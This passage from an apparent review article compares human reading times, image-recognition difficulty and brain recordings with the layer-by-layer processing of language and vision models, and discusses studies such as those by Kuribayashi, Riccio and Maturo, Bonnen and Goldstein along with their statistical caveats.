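Not every N400 dataset followed this pattern. In one, the earliest layers fitted best with both lenses. In another, the first fifth of the layers fitted best with the logit lens and the last fifth with the tuned lens, so the conclusion depended on the readout method. The association between fast measures and early layers also did not hold for some less common measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

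When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, the effect of size mostly reversed, and larger models fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better. Larger models still did worse on the Maze task on Natural Stories.

Choosing the best layer favours larger models, because the largest OPT model has 64 layers and GPT-2 small has only 12. The researchers also chose each layer using the same data they used to report its fit. But a few layers that fit well by chance are unlikely to explain the result, because for gaze durations and self-paced reading, typically around 80% of the inner layers in the billion-parameter models did better than the best final layer in the same family.

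The reversal is less certain outside English. Across 13 languages and five multilingual models, an inner layer fitted reading times best in more than four fifths of cases, though it was usually a later layer than in English. In several languages, larger models still fitted worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that multilingual models may process other languages partly through English in their middle layers, which would make the readouts harder to compare.

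Predictions from early layers depend mostly on nearby words. Surprisal from these layers correlated strongly with surprisal from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. In later layers, that correlation weakened and the readouts became more like the output of the largest OPT model. People reading at normal speed may also rely mainly on nearby words because they have limited memory for earlier ones, which could explain why early layers resemble them. The Maze task requires more use of the wider context, which would explain why later layers fit it better.

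Inner layers had the greatest advantage over the last one for long and infrequent words. This fits the finding about names, since an early layer has not yet used all the context and stored knowledge that make a rare name predictable.

These results show that large models contain human-like predictions, but not that models become more human-like as they get better at the training objective. Training improves the final output, but the best fit to ordinary reading again comes from a weaker next-token predictor, in this case the early readouts. The comparison with bigrams suggests that any predictor with limited access to context would fit about as well. It is also plausible that early layers are human-like because training shaped them as steps towards a good prediction, but that explanation is less simple.

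### Sentences that mislead the reader

Local context helps little in garden-path sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Most readers first take "fed" as the main verb. At "remained", they have to reinterpret "fed the lamb" as describing the girl, meaning that someone fed her the lamb. Adding "who was" before "fed" prevents the mistake, and people read "remained" faster.

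In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) tested whether any layer predicts this slowdown. They used self-paced reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected from over 2,000 people. The materials cover five difficult constructions, with 24 pairs of sentences for each. Some pairs differ only by a comma, as in "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" and "When the girl attacked, the lamb remained relatively calm".

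The researchers first fitted a regression to other sentences from the same experiment, which gave them the reading time associated with each unit of surprisal. They then used this regression to predict how much slower people would be at the critical word and the word after it. Suppose each bit adds 4 milliseconds and "remained" has 8 bits more surprisal in the misleading version. The predicted slowdown is then 32 milliseconds. If people actually slow down by 100 milliseconds, surprisal accounts for only about a third of the effect. (These numbers are invented.)

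In all 19 models, every layer underestimated the human slowdown. Later layers came closer, which is the opposite of the pattern in ordinary reading. Early layers gave "remained" almost the same surprisal in both versions, probably because they are too sensitive to the words "the lamb remained", which are normal on their own, and not sensitive enough to the beginning of the sentence. The tuned lens gave much the same results for the models that have one.

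A second analysis measured how well each layer predicted individual reading times. Near the critical word of the misleading sentences, later layers tended to fit the reading times better in 88 of the 95 combinations of model and construction. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, the correlation between depth and fit was 0.88 for sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, and −0.83 at the same place in the clear versions.

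All of these data come from self-paced reading, which early layers usually fit best, so the type of measure can't be the only thing that determines which layer fits best. This supports the explanation that layers differ in how much context they use over the explanation that they match earlier and later stages of human processing.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also measured how much a model's prediction changes between the first layer and the last. A word might be harder for people to process if the model's early prediction needs a large revision. Their most successful measure of this change was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The measures of change usually improved predictions of reading times in the experiment as a whole, and in several cases the Jensen-Shannon divergence explained variation in reading times that final-layer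 surprisal did not. But they still underestimated the slowdown on the misleading sentences, predicting less than 10 milliseconds.

These sentence pairs are better evidence about shared input properties than ordinary text, because the researchers know what they changed. The same ambiguity slows people and raises surprisal in the later layers of models. The missing part of the slowdown may come from reanalysis, which psycholinguists often describe as a separate operation that starts when an interpretation fails. A forward pass has no such operation, since it can't return to an earlier layer when a prediction turns out to be wrong.

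### Resolution depth

The studies above choose one layer for a whole dataset or compare two layers. Riccio and Maturo instead calculated, for each word, where in the network its surprisal changes. They call this its resolution depth. If $s_i$ is the word's surprisal at readout $i$, and the model has $L$ layers, the resolution depth is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}|s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i-\tfrac12}{L}$$

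Readout 0 comes before the first layer. $v_i$ is the midpoint of the step from one readout to the next, on a scale from 0 (the start of the network) to 1 (the end). $D$ is the average position of the steps, weighted by how much the surprisal changes at each. If the change is spread evenly over the layers, $D$ is 0.5 for any number of layers.

Consider two words in a model with four layers:

| | Readout 0 | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Resolution depth |
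|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Second word | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.70 |

The midpoints of the four steps are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The surprisal of the first word falls by 3, 1, 3 and 1, so

$$D = \frac{3(0.125) + 1(0.375) + 3(0.625) + 1(0.875)}{8} = \frac{3.5}{8} \approx 0.44$$

For the second word, the falls are 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 4:

$$D = \frac{0.5(0.125) + 0.5(0.375) + 3(0.625) + 4(0.875)}{8} = \frac{5.625}{8} \approx 0.70$$

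Both words end with a surprisal of 4, so surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for them if they are otherwise alike. If late resolution also matters, people should take longer to read the second word.

Riccio and Maturo tested this on 81,957 words from eight English reading corpora, using the tuned lens on ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Their regressions already included word length, word frequency, final-layer surprisal, entropy, the total change in surprisal across the layers, and surprisal from the best inner layer. They chose that layer without using the held-out words, so it was not evaluated on the same data used to choose it.

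The slowdown for late-resolved words extended to the words after them. Adding the resolution depths of a word and the word before it to the regression improved held-out predictions of reading time by 0.26 millinats (thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood) per word ($p = 0.001$). The regression with resolution depth therefore gave the observed reading time of a typical word a probability density only about 1.00026 times as high as the regression without it did. At that rate, it would take around 11,500 words to make the data twenty times as likely with resolution depth as without it.

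By comparison, adding final-layer surprisal to the baseline improved predictions by 12.05 millinats per word, so the gain from resolution depth was about 2% as large. The slowdown is also small. For GPT-2 on the OneStop corpus of newspaper articles, one of the two cases where the effect was strongest, an increase of one standard deviation in resolution depth lengthened the time on a word by 0.6% to 1.3%, or about 2 to 4 milliseconds for a word that takes 300 milliseconds. For most of the Pythia models on Natural Stories, the slowdown was less than 1 millisecond.

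### How reliable the small effect is

The figure of 0.26 weights every word equally, so it is dominated by two large corpora that together contain 72% of the words. Riccio and Maturo also ran a random-effects analysis, which treats the eight corpora as a sample from a wider population of texts and readers. In that analysis, the average gain was 0.07 millinats (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.56), which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.37$). This analysis leaves it unclear whether adding resolution depth would improve predictions for a new corpus.

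Part of the difficulty is that each variable added to a regression brings more coefficients to estimate, and errors in those estimates make held-out predictions worse, especially in a small corpus. To separate this effect from the information in resolution depth, Riccio and Maturo randomly reordered all the readouts except the final one and recalculated $D$. The shuffled version adds just as many coefficients but no longer describes how the prediction actually developed across the layers.

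Shuffling removed the gain, leaving −0.016 millinats per word. True resolution depth did better than the shuffled version in seven of the eight corpora, with a random-effects average difference of 0.23 ($p = 0.016$). The order of the layers therefore seems to contain some information about reading times, though adding it doesn't reliably improve predictions overall.

The effect also depends on the combination of model and text. GPT-2's gain came almost entirely from OneStop and Pythia's from Natural Stories, and only the OPT models kept a significant gain without either. If resolution depth measured a general property of words that slows readers, we would expect it to help on more of the same texts across model families.

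Four untrained networks showed no gain (−0.03, $p = 0.75$), while the trained models gained 0.22 in the matching analysis. Both analyses used the logit lens, because tuned lenses exist only for trained models. With this lens, nearly all of the trained models' gain came from the first step after readout 0, and without that step it fell to 0.01. The untrained control therefore rules out architecture and tokenisation as the source of an effect near the start of the network. It provides little evidence about the later layers, where most of the information appears with the tuned lens.

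### Late processing or a better estimate of surprise

Resolution depth could predict reading times without telling us anything about time. If a word's surprisal only decreases across the layers, as in both examples, its average over the whole network is

$$\bar{s} = s_L + D\,(s_0 - s_L)$$

This gives $4 + 0.4375 \times 8 = 7.5$ for the first word and about 9.6 for the second. If a reader's expectations are closer to an average over the layers than to the final output, the second word would be more surprising to the reader. Surprisal theory would then predict the longer reading time without reference to late processing.

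The data don't clearly favour either explanation. On its own, average surprisal improved predictions by 0.14 millinats per word. Adding resolution depth improved them by another 0.10, but this further improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.067$). Since average surprisal doesn't depend on the order of the inner layers, much of the effect could come from a better estimate of how surprised people are. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that final-layer surprisal is not the best estimate for ordinary reading, which supports this possibility.

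Riccio and Maturo found no gain from adding prediction depth (−0.004, $p = 0.52$), which is closer to the "time to decision" that Hu and colleagues used for choices between two answers. One reason may be that they based it on the model's top-ranked token, which is often not the word that the reader sees. A model can settle early on "dog" as its best guess while the probability of the actual next word, "cat", keeps changing until the last layer. Decisions about capitals avoid this problem because the researchers specify the two answers to follow. Still, these data do not support the most direct version of the idea, that people read slowly where a model settles late.

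Riccio and Maturo propose separating the two explanations with experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability the same. If people were slower when the prediction needed more computation, a better estimate of surprisal could not explain the slowdown.

### Which words are hard for both

At a given level of final surprisal, the late-resolved words were usually shorter and more frequent than the early-resolved ones, and were somewhat more often function words (55% against 50%). With the largest GPT-2 model on OneStop, the most common late-resolved words of medium surprisal included "and", "in", "a", "to" and "of", while the early-resolved ones included "have", "has", "is" and "was". This is consistent with the finding that function words generally settle early, because most function words are easy to predict, whereas this comparison matches them with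 equally surprising words.

Riccio and Maturo note that many of the late-resolved words begin a new phrase. In "She read the letter in the kitchen", the words just before "in" leave open whether the sentence will end, continue with "and", or say where she was. A model needs the wider context to judge which is most likely. Readers may need it too, and they do much of their slowing down on the following word.

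This is a reasonable candidate for a shared input property, but the evidence is weaker than for misleading sentences. Readers may slow down at the start of a phrase because they are still putting together the previous one, even if the next word is easy to predict. In the garden-path experiment, adding a comma makes the same words easier for people and more predictable for the later layers of models. No one has yet made a comparable change that lets models resolve a word at an earlier layer without changing its final probability, so the link between late resolution and slow reading is still a small correlation in ordinary text.

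## Image difficulty and the time people need

Words in ordinary text differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference slows a reader. Researchers have more control with photographs, because they can blur a picture, cover part of it or rotate the object without changing the right answer. They can then check whether people and vision models have trouble with the same images, and whether people also take longer on the images a model identifies late in its processing.

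### Prediction depth in image classifiers

The term "prediction depth" comes from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, in which Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur studied networks that classify small images. They got an answer from each layer by comparing images, rather than by applying the network's final classification step to earlier layers. They stored the vectors that each layer computes for the training images and then, for any other image, found the 30 training images with the most similar vectors at that layer. The most common label among those 30 is the layer's answer. As in language models, the prediction depth is the layer from which this answer stays the same as the network's final answer.

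The networks' answers generally settled early for clear, typical pictures and late for confusing or mislabelled ones. Networks with different random starting weights largely agreed on which pictures settled early and which settled late. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, agreed with each other more than either did with a network without such filters. Answers that settled late were also less likely to be right, and the networks took longer to learn the images involved during training.

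Baldock and colleagues measured the prediction depth of each image twice, in networks that had trained on the image with its label and in networks that had never seen it. Comparing the two measurements separates some of the reasons why an image is hard. A bird in flight against a blue sky looks like an airplane, so networks that hadn't seen the picture settled early on a wrong answer, while networks that had trained on it grouped it with other birds only in late layers. With ostriches, networks settled late on new pictures, but networks that had learned the pictures' labels grouped them with other birds early. A low prediction depth therefore doesn't always mean that an image is easy in the usual sense, because the network may have quickly made a mistake.

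In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues trained a network with an objective that didn't reward confident answers, and its predictions settled only in the last layers. The layer at which predictions settle evidently depends on more than the architecture and the photographs. But the researchers also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the network was barely more accurate than an untrained one. The study included no people, so it can't show which training objective would produce more human-like depths.

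### Agreement about errors

Meding and colleagues compared people and networks directly by showing people pairs of images. Every network had classified one image in each pair correctly, and none had classified the other correctly. People had to choose the image that was easier for a network. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time overall, and individual participants ranged from 72% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

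The pairs contained only these extremes, so the result doesn't show that people could rank the many images in between. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong, the networks' agreement on the rest fell close to chance in many cases.

In a second experiment, eight people described 100 images of each type. The networks correctly classified 61% of the images in which the objects looked normal and 34% of those in which the objects were presented very oddly. They also correctly classified 64% of the images with a clear main category and 37% of those without one. The second difference may have little to do with processing. If a photograph shows a keyboard, a mug and a lamp but its official label is "lamp", a network that outputs "mug" is marked wrong even though it has correctly recognised an object in the photograph.

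Predicting a network's errors is also different from making the same errors. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who made 85,120 classifications of the same distorted images. The 17 image sets included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with several kinds of noise and blur. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. The short display was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, which has no counterpart in most of the models.

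Simple agreement is a poor measure of whether two observers make the same errors. If both are right 95% of the time, they will agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), corrects for this. Let $p_h$ and $p_m$ be the accuracies of a person and a model, and $o$ the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be

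$$e = p_h p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

$\kappa$ is 0 when two observers (people or models) agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. For example, if both are right 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance, $e$, is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. If they are both right or both wrong on 76% of the images, $\kappa$ is $(0.76 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.25$.

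By 2021, the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the distorted sets, but they still got different images wrong than people did. Models agreed much more with one another. Meding and colleagues report that error consistency between the convolutional networks in *Beyond accuracy* was 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on three sets of unfamiliar images.

Geirhos and colleagues found little sign that the training objective caused the remaining gap. They tested eight self-supervised models, which learn from images without category labels, and found only marginal differences between them and ordinary classifiers. Three of the eight did better on some distortions, such as noise and low contrast. But classifiers trained on images cropped, recoloured and blurred in the same way did equally well, so the advantage came from the altered training images. Training on more images improved robustness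 the most, and often made the models' errors more like people's.

These results concern which images people get wrong, not how long people take to respond. Hu and colleagues compared layer readouts with response times using the same human data.

### How long people need to see an image

One way to measure the time an image requires is to record how long people take to decide whether it contains a given kind of object. *How hard can it be?* (2017) defined a photograph's difficulty as this time and collected these times for 11,540 photographs. In a cluttered scene, people may spend much of that time searching for the object rather than recognising it.

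In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) cropped each photograph around its object to reduce the need for search. They showed images for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask to disrupt further processing. Participants then had unlimited time to choose one of 50 object names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest display at which at least half of the participants recognised the object. Unlike response time, it doesn't include the time to find the right name and click on it.

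The researchers obtained 200,382 judgments of 4,771 images and compared the viewing times people needed with measurements from a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. The network's answer settled in later layers for images that people needed to see for longer. The network also learned these images later in training, and smaller changes to their pixels were enough to make it misclassify them.

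It is unclear how closely these three measures are related to difficulty. According to the paper's introduction, they account for about half of the variance in difficulty. In the results, a regression using all three put 47.7% of images in the correct viewing-time group (short, medium or 10 seconds). That figure is the regression's classification accuracy, not the share of variance it explains, and guessing would be right about 33% of the time if the groups were equally large.

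Some of the mismatch must come from noise in the human data, since only seven people saw each image at each duration. If 60% of people would recognise an object at 100 milliseconds, there is still about a 29% chance that fewer than half of a random group of seven would recognise it, which would make the image appear harder than it is. Even a perfect measure of the network's processing couldn't predict such errors.

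The experiment also shows that many of the hard images contained enough information for a correct answer. In the laboratory, people who saw the images for 10 seconds were nearly always right, even about the hardest ones. Most models did much worse on those images, and lost information can't explain the difference.

People needed about as long for photographs from ObjectNet, which contributors took of objects in their homes, as for photographs from ImageNet, a large web collection that many vision models learn from. Networks trained on such collections usually do much worse on ObjectNet, so part of what makes a picture hard for them is how much it differs from their training images. As CLIP models grew, they came closer than the other model families to the human pattern of doing about equally well on both collections. CLIP learns to match images with text, but it also learned from far more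 images than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so its success can't be attributed to its objective alone.

### Finding the odd object

The figure of 31 milliseconds per layer comes from *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* by Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa. In each trial, people saw two images of the same object from different viewpoints and one image of a different object, and had to pick out the different object. The objects ranged from chairs and cars to abstract shapes no one had seen before. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online.

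The main model, VGGT, was trained on sets of images, each showing one scene from several viewpoints. Its objective was to predict where the cameras were and how far away each visible point was. It was never trained on the odd-one-out task or on human responses.

The model could nevertheless answer because it also estimates how reliable its predictions are. For each pixel $i$, it predicts a distance $\hat d_i$ and a confidence $c_i$. In simplified form, the part of the loss for distance is

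$$\sum_i \big(c_i\,|\hat d_i - d_i| - \alpha \log c_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the true distance and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term makes it costly to be confident about a bad prediction. Without the second term, the model could avoid all cost by setting its confidence to zero. For a pixel with error $\epsilon$, the best confidence is $\alpha/\epsilon$, so it halves when the error doubles.

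Two views of the same object share surface points, which help the model work out distances. The model should be less confident when the views show different objects, because they don't share these points. Bonnen and colleagues gave the model every pair of images and counted the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as its answer.

| | Accuracy (0% is guessing, 100% is perfect) |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
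| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant ($p = 0.110$). A score of 78.9% on this scale corresponds to being right about 86% of the time on a task with three options. VGGT processes its input with DINOv2-Large, a vision model that learned from single images.

People also did better on problems where VGGT was more confident. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the problems into 30 groups by the difference in confidence between the matching pair and the others. Human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident, and the correlation across groups was 0.83.

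The comparison between processing and response time used a different readout. At each of VGGT's 24 layers, the least similar of the three images counted as that layer's answer. The "solution layer" is the first layer at which this answer is right and stays right through the remaining layers. Average response times for groups of problems ranged from 3,238 to 4,240 milliseconds, and their correlation with the solution layer was 0.80.

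### What averaging does to the correlation

A correlation of 0.80 between group averages says little about single problems. Many things besides the solution layer affect how long someone takes, and they partly cancel out in an average. Let $r$ be the correlation for single problems, and suppose that each group contains $k$ problems with the same solution layer. The correlation across the group averages is then approximately

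$$r_{\text{groups}} = \sqrt{\frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}$$

With $r = 0.16$ and groups of 80 problems, this gives a correlation of 0.82. A relationship that accounts for under 3% of the variation among individual problems can therefore look very strong after averaging.

These numbers are realistic. When Bonnen and colleagues held the model's confidence fixed, the correlation between solution layer and response time fell to 0.159, with a $p$ value of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. A correlation that small needs around 1,500 data points to have such a $p$ value, so it presumably comes from single problems. The regression on averages used 19 groups. The correlation for single problems without the confidence control is probably somewhat higher than 0.159, but averaging explains at least part of the difference between 0.80 and 0.159.

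The researchers interpret the remaining correlation as evidence that the solution layer reflects more than general difficulty. The correlation could also arise if confidence and solution layer are both imperfect measures of the same difficulty. Each would miss part of it, so either could improve a prediction based on the other. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the match in timing may reflect shared demands of the task instead of a shared way of solving it. They also note that people move their eyes from image to image during those three or four seconds, and the model has no equivalent process.

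The large gap between VGGT and DINOv2 doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either. VGGT learned from sets of views instead of unrelated images, has more layers, and can process two images together. The researchers also read out its answers differently. Three other models that learned from multiple views fell short of human accuracy, so multi-view training alone is not enough to reach it. A much better comparison would be between VGGT and a network with the same architecture, trained on the same multi-view scenes with a different objective.

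### Networks that can take more time

Recurrent networks apply the same layers repeatedly, so the number of steps is a more natural counterpart to human time than depth is. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained networks with six layers and five time steps to classify small photographs. The network makes a prediction at every step and assigns each step a weight. Its final answer is the weighted average of the five predictions, and the "time used" is the weighted average of the step numbers. For example, if the weights for an image are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the first three steps, the time used is $0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4$ steps.

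The loss combined classification error with a price on time (and in some experiments also on the network's size):

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \times \text{time used}$$

Training penalizes the network for relying on later steps, so it does better to rely on an early step whenever later ones would improve the answer too little to offset the penalty. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for settling an easy token early. The network still runs all five steps on every image, so the time used measures how much the answer depends on later steps, not how much computation is saved.

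Butkus and colleagues compared the average time used by 100 such networks with response times from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which about 50 people classified each of 10,000 photographs. The correlations below are between the rank orders of the two times.

| Images | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 0.299 |
| Median response time under 2,000 ms | 9,211 | 0.249 |
| Median response time under 1,500 ms | 5,993 | 0.150 |
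| Median response time under 1,200 ms | 110 | −0.044 |
| Everyone chose the same label | 3,565 | 0.213 |

The correlation across all images is modest, accounting for about 9% of the variation in ranks, but it doesn't come from averaging over groups of images. It weakens among faster images partly because their response times differ less. For the 110 fastest images, the estimate is too uncertain to show that the relationship disappears.

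The human times include finding the right label among ten and clicking on it, which Butkus and colleagues estimate added around a second. If some labels were easier to find than others, people would have been faster on those categories even if their images were no easier to recognise. People and networks were both fastest on cars and slowest on deer, so differences between categories may contribute to the correlation for images. Horses were an exception, as people recognised them quickly and the networks took longer. Repeating the analysis within each category would remove this problem.

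The correlation fell only from 0.299 to 0.258 when the researchers controlled for disagreement among people. It also remained for images that everyone labelled the same way, so ambiguity about the label doesn't fully explain it. But those images may still have differed in clarity, since a slightly blurred cat can take longer to recognise even if everyone eventually recognises it.

An experiment with partly covered images provides more direct evidence about the networks. Covering a fifth of each image reduced their accuracy from 87.2% to 67.7% and increased the steps they used from 2.73 to 2.87, although they had never trained on covered images. An increase would be expected if missing information requires more processing, but this one was only about 5%. The human response times were for uncovered images, so the experiment can't show whether covering part of an image slows people to a similar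 degree.

### Trading speed for accuracy

Recurrent networks can trade accuracy for speed, much as people do when they hurry. Butkus and colleagues describe earlier work by Spoerer and others (2020) in which a network stops once its confidence reaches a threshold. This method needs no penalty for time during training, and the time a network takes to reach the threshold can also predict human response times. Networks may therefore not need a time penalty to resemble people in this way. Butkus and colleagues report correlations only for networks trained with such a penalty, so those correlations don't show how much it adds.

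In these networks, hurrying reduced accuracy more when the network was small. Raising the penalty on time from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy only from 88% to 85% when the network could use all its layers and channels without penalty. When size was also heavily penalized, accuracy fell from 54% to 38%. Small networks seem to depend more on extra steps because they can do less in each one.

For people, the closest evidence comes from Mayo and colleagues, who found that accuracy dropped steeply when they showed hard images only briefly. This isn't quite the same trade-off, because their participants had little time to look but unlimited time to answer. A proper comparison would test people and networks on the same images, with time limits for both. If people and networks process images similarly, the images that people get wrong under a time limit should be the ones that a network gets right only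 at later steps.

More processing does not always help a network. Baldock and colleagues selected the 100 images that most strongly showed the ostrich pattern, in which the network's prediction settles in a late layer when the image is new but in an early layer when the network has learned its label. A readout from the fourth layer classified 98% of these images correctly, compared with 25% for the full network. The selection favoured this result because it used the correct labels to find images on which early layers pointed to the right category and later layers to another. Still, evidence for the right answer did not keep accumulating with depth on these images.

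### Which properties make images hard

Several properties recur in images that are hard for people, models or both. The last column is for a solver with perfect knowledge of what objects look like, which would have difficulty only when the image doesn't contain enough evidence.

| Property | Evidence | Hard for any solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and low contrast | Geirhos and colleagues tested people and models on images with these distortions | Yes, once the distortion removes the necessary detail |
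| Hidden parts and poor lighting | Common among images that people need longer to see (Mayo and colleagues); covering images increases the time networks use (Butkus and colleagues) | Yes, if the missing parts identify the object |
| Unusual view | Networks are less accurate when the presentation is odd (Meding and colleagues) | Only if the view hides identifying parts |
| Atypical example of a category | People need longer viewing times (Mayo and colleagues); networks use later layers (Baldock and colleagues) or more steps (Butkus and colleagues) | No, if the object is clearly visible |
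| Similar alternatives | Images that resemble two categories can settle late (Baldock and colleagues); similar objects make the odd one harder to find (Bonnen and colleagues) | Only if the visible differences are very small |

The evidence for these properties varies in strength. Mayo and colleagues identified hidden parts, lighting and atypical examples by looking at their images. When they tested existing labels for 16 properties, including pose and lighting, they found no correlation with viewing time. They concluded that hard images are atypical in many different ways. Meding and colleagues likewise found no single property that explained which images all networks got wrong. Experiments that deliberately cover or distort images provide stronger evidence, but these changes are also the most likely to make images hard for any system.

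Atypical examples are more useful for the question of human-like processing. A clear photograph of an ostrich contains plenty of evidence that it shows a bird, so a solver with perfect knowledge would classify it easily, but a learner that has mostly seen small garden birds finds it hard. People and networks may both have this difficulty because they have seen more typical birds. If so, it is similar to the early lead of Chicago over Springfield.

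Experience alone could produce that similarity under many training objectives. Researchers could test this by training networks on photographs in which ostriches are common and garden birds are rare, just as they could edit a corpus to make Springfield the famous city.

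## Brain recordings and the order of processing stages

A response time measures the total duration of a person's processing, but brain recordings can follow it over time or across brain areas. Researchers can therefore test whether people go through processing stages in the same order as a network's layers. Layer activity and brain signals have no common unit, so researchers must fit a mapping between them to compare them, and critics have questioned how much a good fit proves.

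### How researchers measure brain alignment

Most of the language studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. fMRI covers the whole brain, but the scanner often produces only one image every second or two, and the blood response lags several seconds behind the neural activity. Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from electrodes placed on the brain's surface. It is fast enough to separate events within a single word, but is available only in patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons.

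Of the 25 fMRI studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 used an encoding model, which works as follows:

1. People read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and store the hidden states from one layer.
3. On part of the data, they fit a linear mapping from the hidden states to the signal in each voxel or electrode.
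4. They use the mapping to predict the signal in the remaining data and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. They repeat the procedure for each layer.

The mapping is often a ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{training data}} \big(y_t - w^\top x_t\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded signal and $x_t$ is the hidden state, which researchers shift by a few seconds for fMRI. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the mapping could fit the training data perfectly but fail to predict new data, because hidden states often have more entries than there are measurements. For example, GPT-2 XL's hidden states have 1,600 entries, while the larger experiment in one widely used fMRI dataset has 384 sentences.

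Brain recordings contain random noise that even a perfect model could not predict, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that the data allow, and often divide the model's correlation by it. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) estimates a ceiling of 0.32 for its data. Its best score after this division was 0.65, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21, or roughly 4% of the variation in the recordings. A high score can therefore mean that a model explains much of the predictable variation, even when that is a small part of the total.

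### Layers and timing during a story

The idea of matching model layers to stages in the brain comes from vision research. Yamins and others (2014) and Cichy and others (2016) reported that successive layers of object-recognition networks matched successive areas of the visual system. Researchers have since found that rankings of vision models depend on how they measure the match. *Only Brains Align with Brains* proposes a stricter test, in which a model should also reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain areas.

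For language, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, looked at whether the order of a model's layers matches the timing of activity within single brain areas. Nine epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers took each word's hidden state from all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and compressed it to 50 numbers. They then fitted a separate mapping to the brain signal for every combination of electrode, layer and lag, with lags from two seconds before the start of a word to two seconds after it, in steps of 25 milliseconds. For each layer, they found the lag at which it best predicted the signal.

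The main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked first.

| Brain area | Electrodes | Correlation between layer number and best lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | No clear relationship |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the three higher language areas, deeper layers matched later activity. The time difference between layers was largest in the temporal pole, where the first layer fitted best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. Results were similar for Llama-2 and for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted badly. An *Author Correction* (2026) replaced a wrongly coloured figure and left the results unchanged.

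The correlations are so high partly because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and so tend to have similar best lags. If the best lag drifts steadily from the first layer to the last for any reason, the correlation will be close to 1 or −1. The very small $p$ values overstate the evidence because they are calculated as if the 48 layers were independent observations. A regression that allowed the relationship to vary between electrodes and between patients is more convincing, and it also found that deeper layers matched later activity.

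Goldstein and colleagues tested whether the order could arise simply because early layers represent the previous word, late layers represent the current one, and the layers in between blend the two. They created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the real first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger relationship between depth and lag than the artificial ones ($p < 0.01$), so the intermediate computations seem to contribute to the order.

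The early end of the sequence is harder to interpret because, 100 milliseconds before a word begins, the listener has not yet heard it. The brain may have predicted the word, but Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the signal could also reflect the words before it. Someone who has just heard "peanut butter and" has brain activity related to those words, and a regression can use that activity to predict "jelly" even if the listener predicted nothing. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes work by Schönmann and others, which found that such dependencies between words can explain the apparent encoding of upcoming words.

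Goldstein and colleagues also tested features from classical linguistics, which has ordered stages of phonemes, morphemes, syntax and meaning. These features predicted the recordings less well than GPT-2 XL did, and the time lags at which they predicted best showed no reliable order. The researchers point out that other ways of encoding the linguistic stages might do better.

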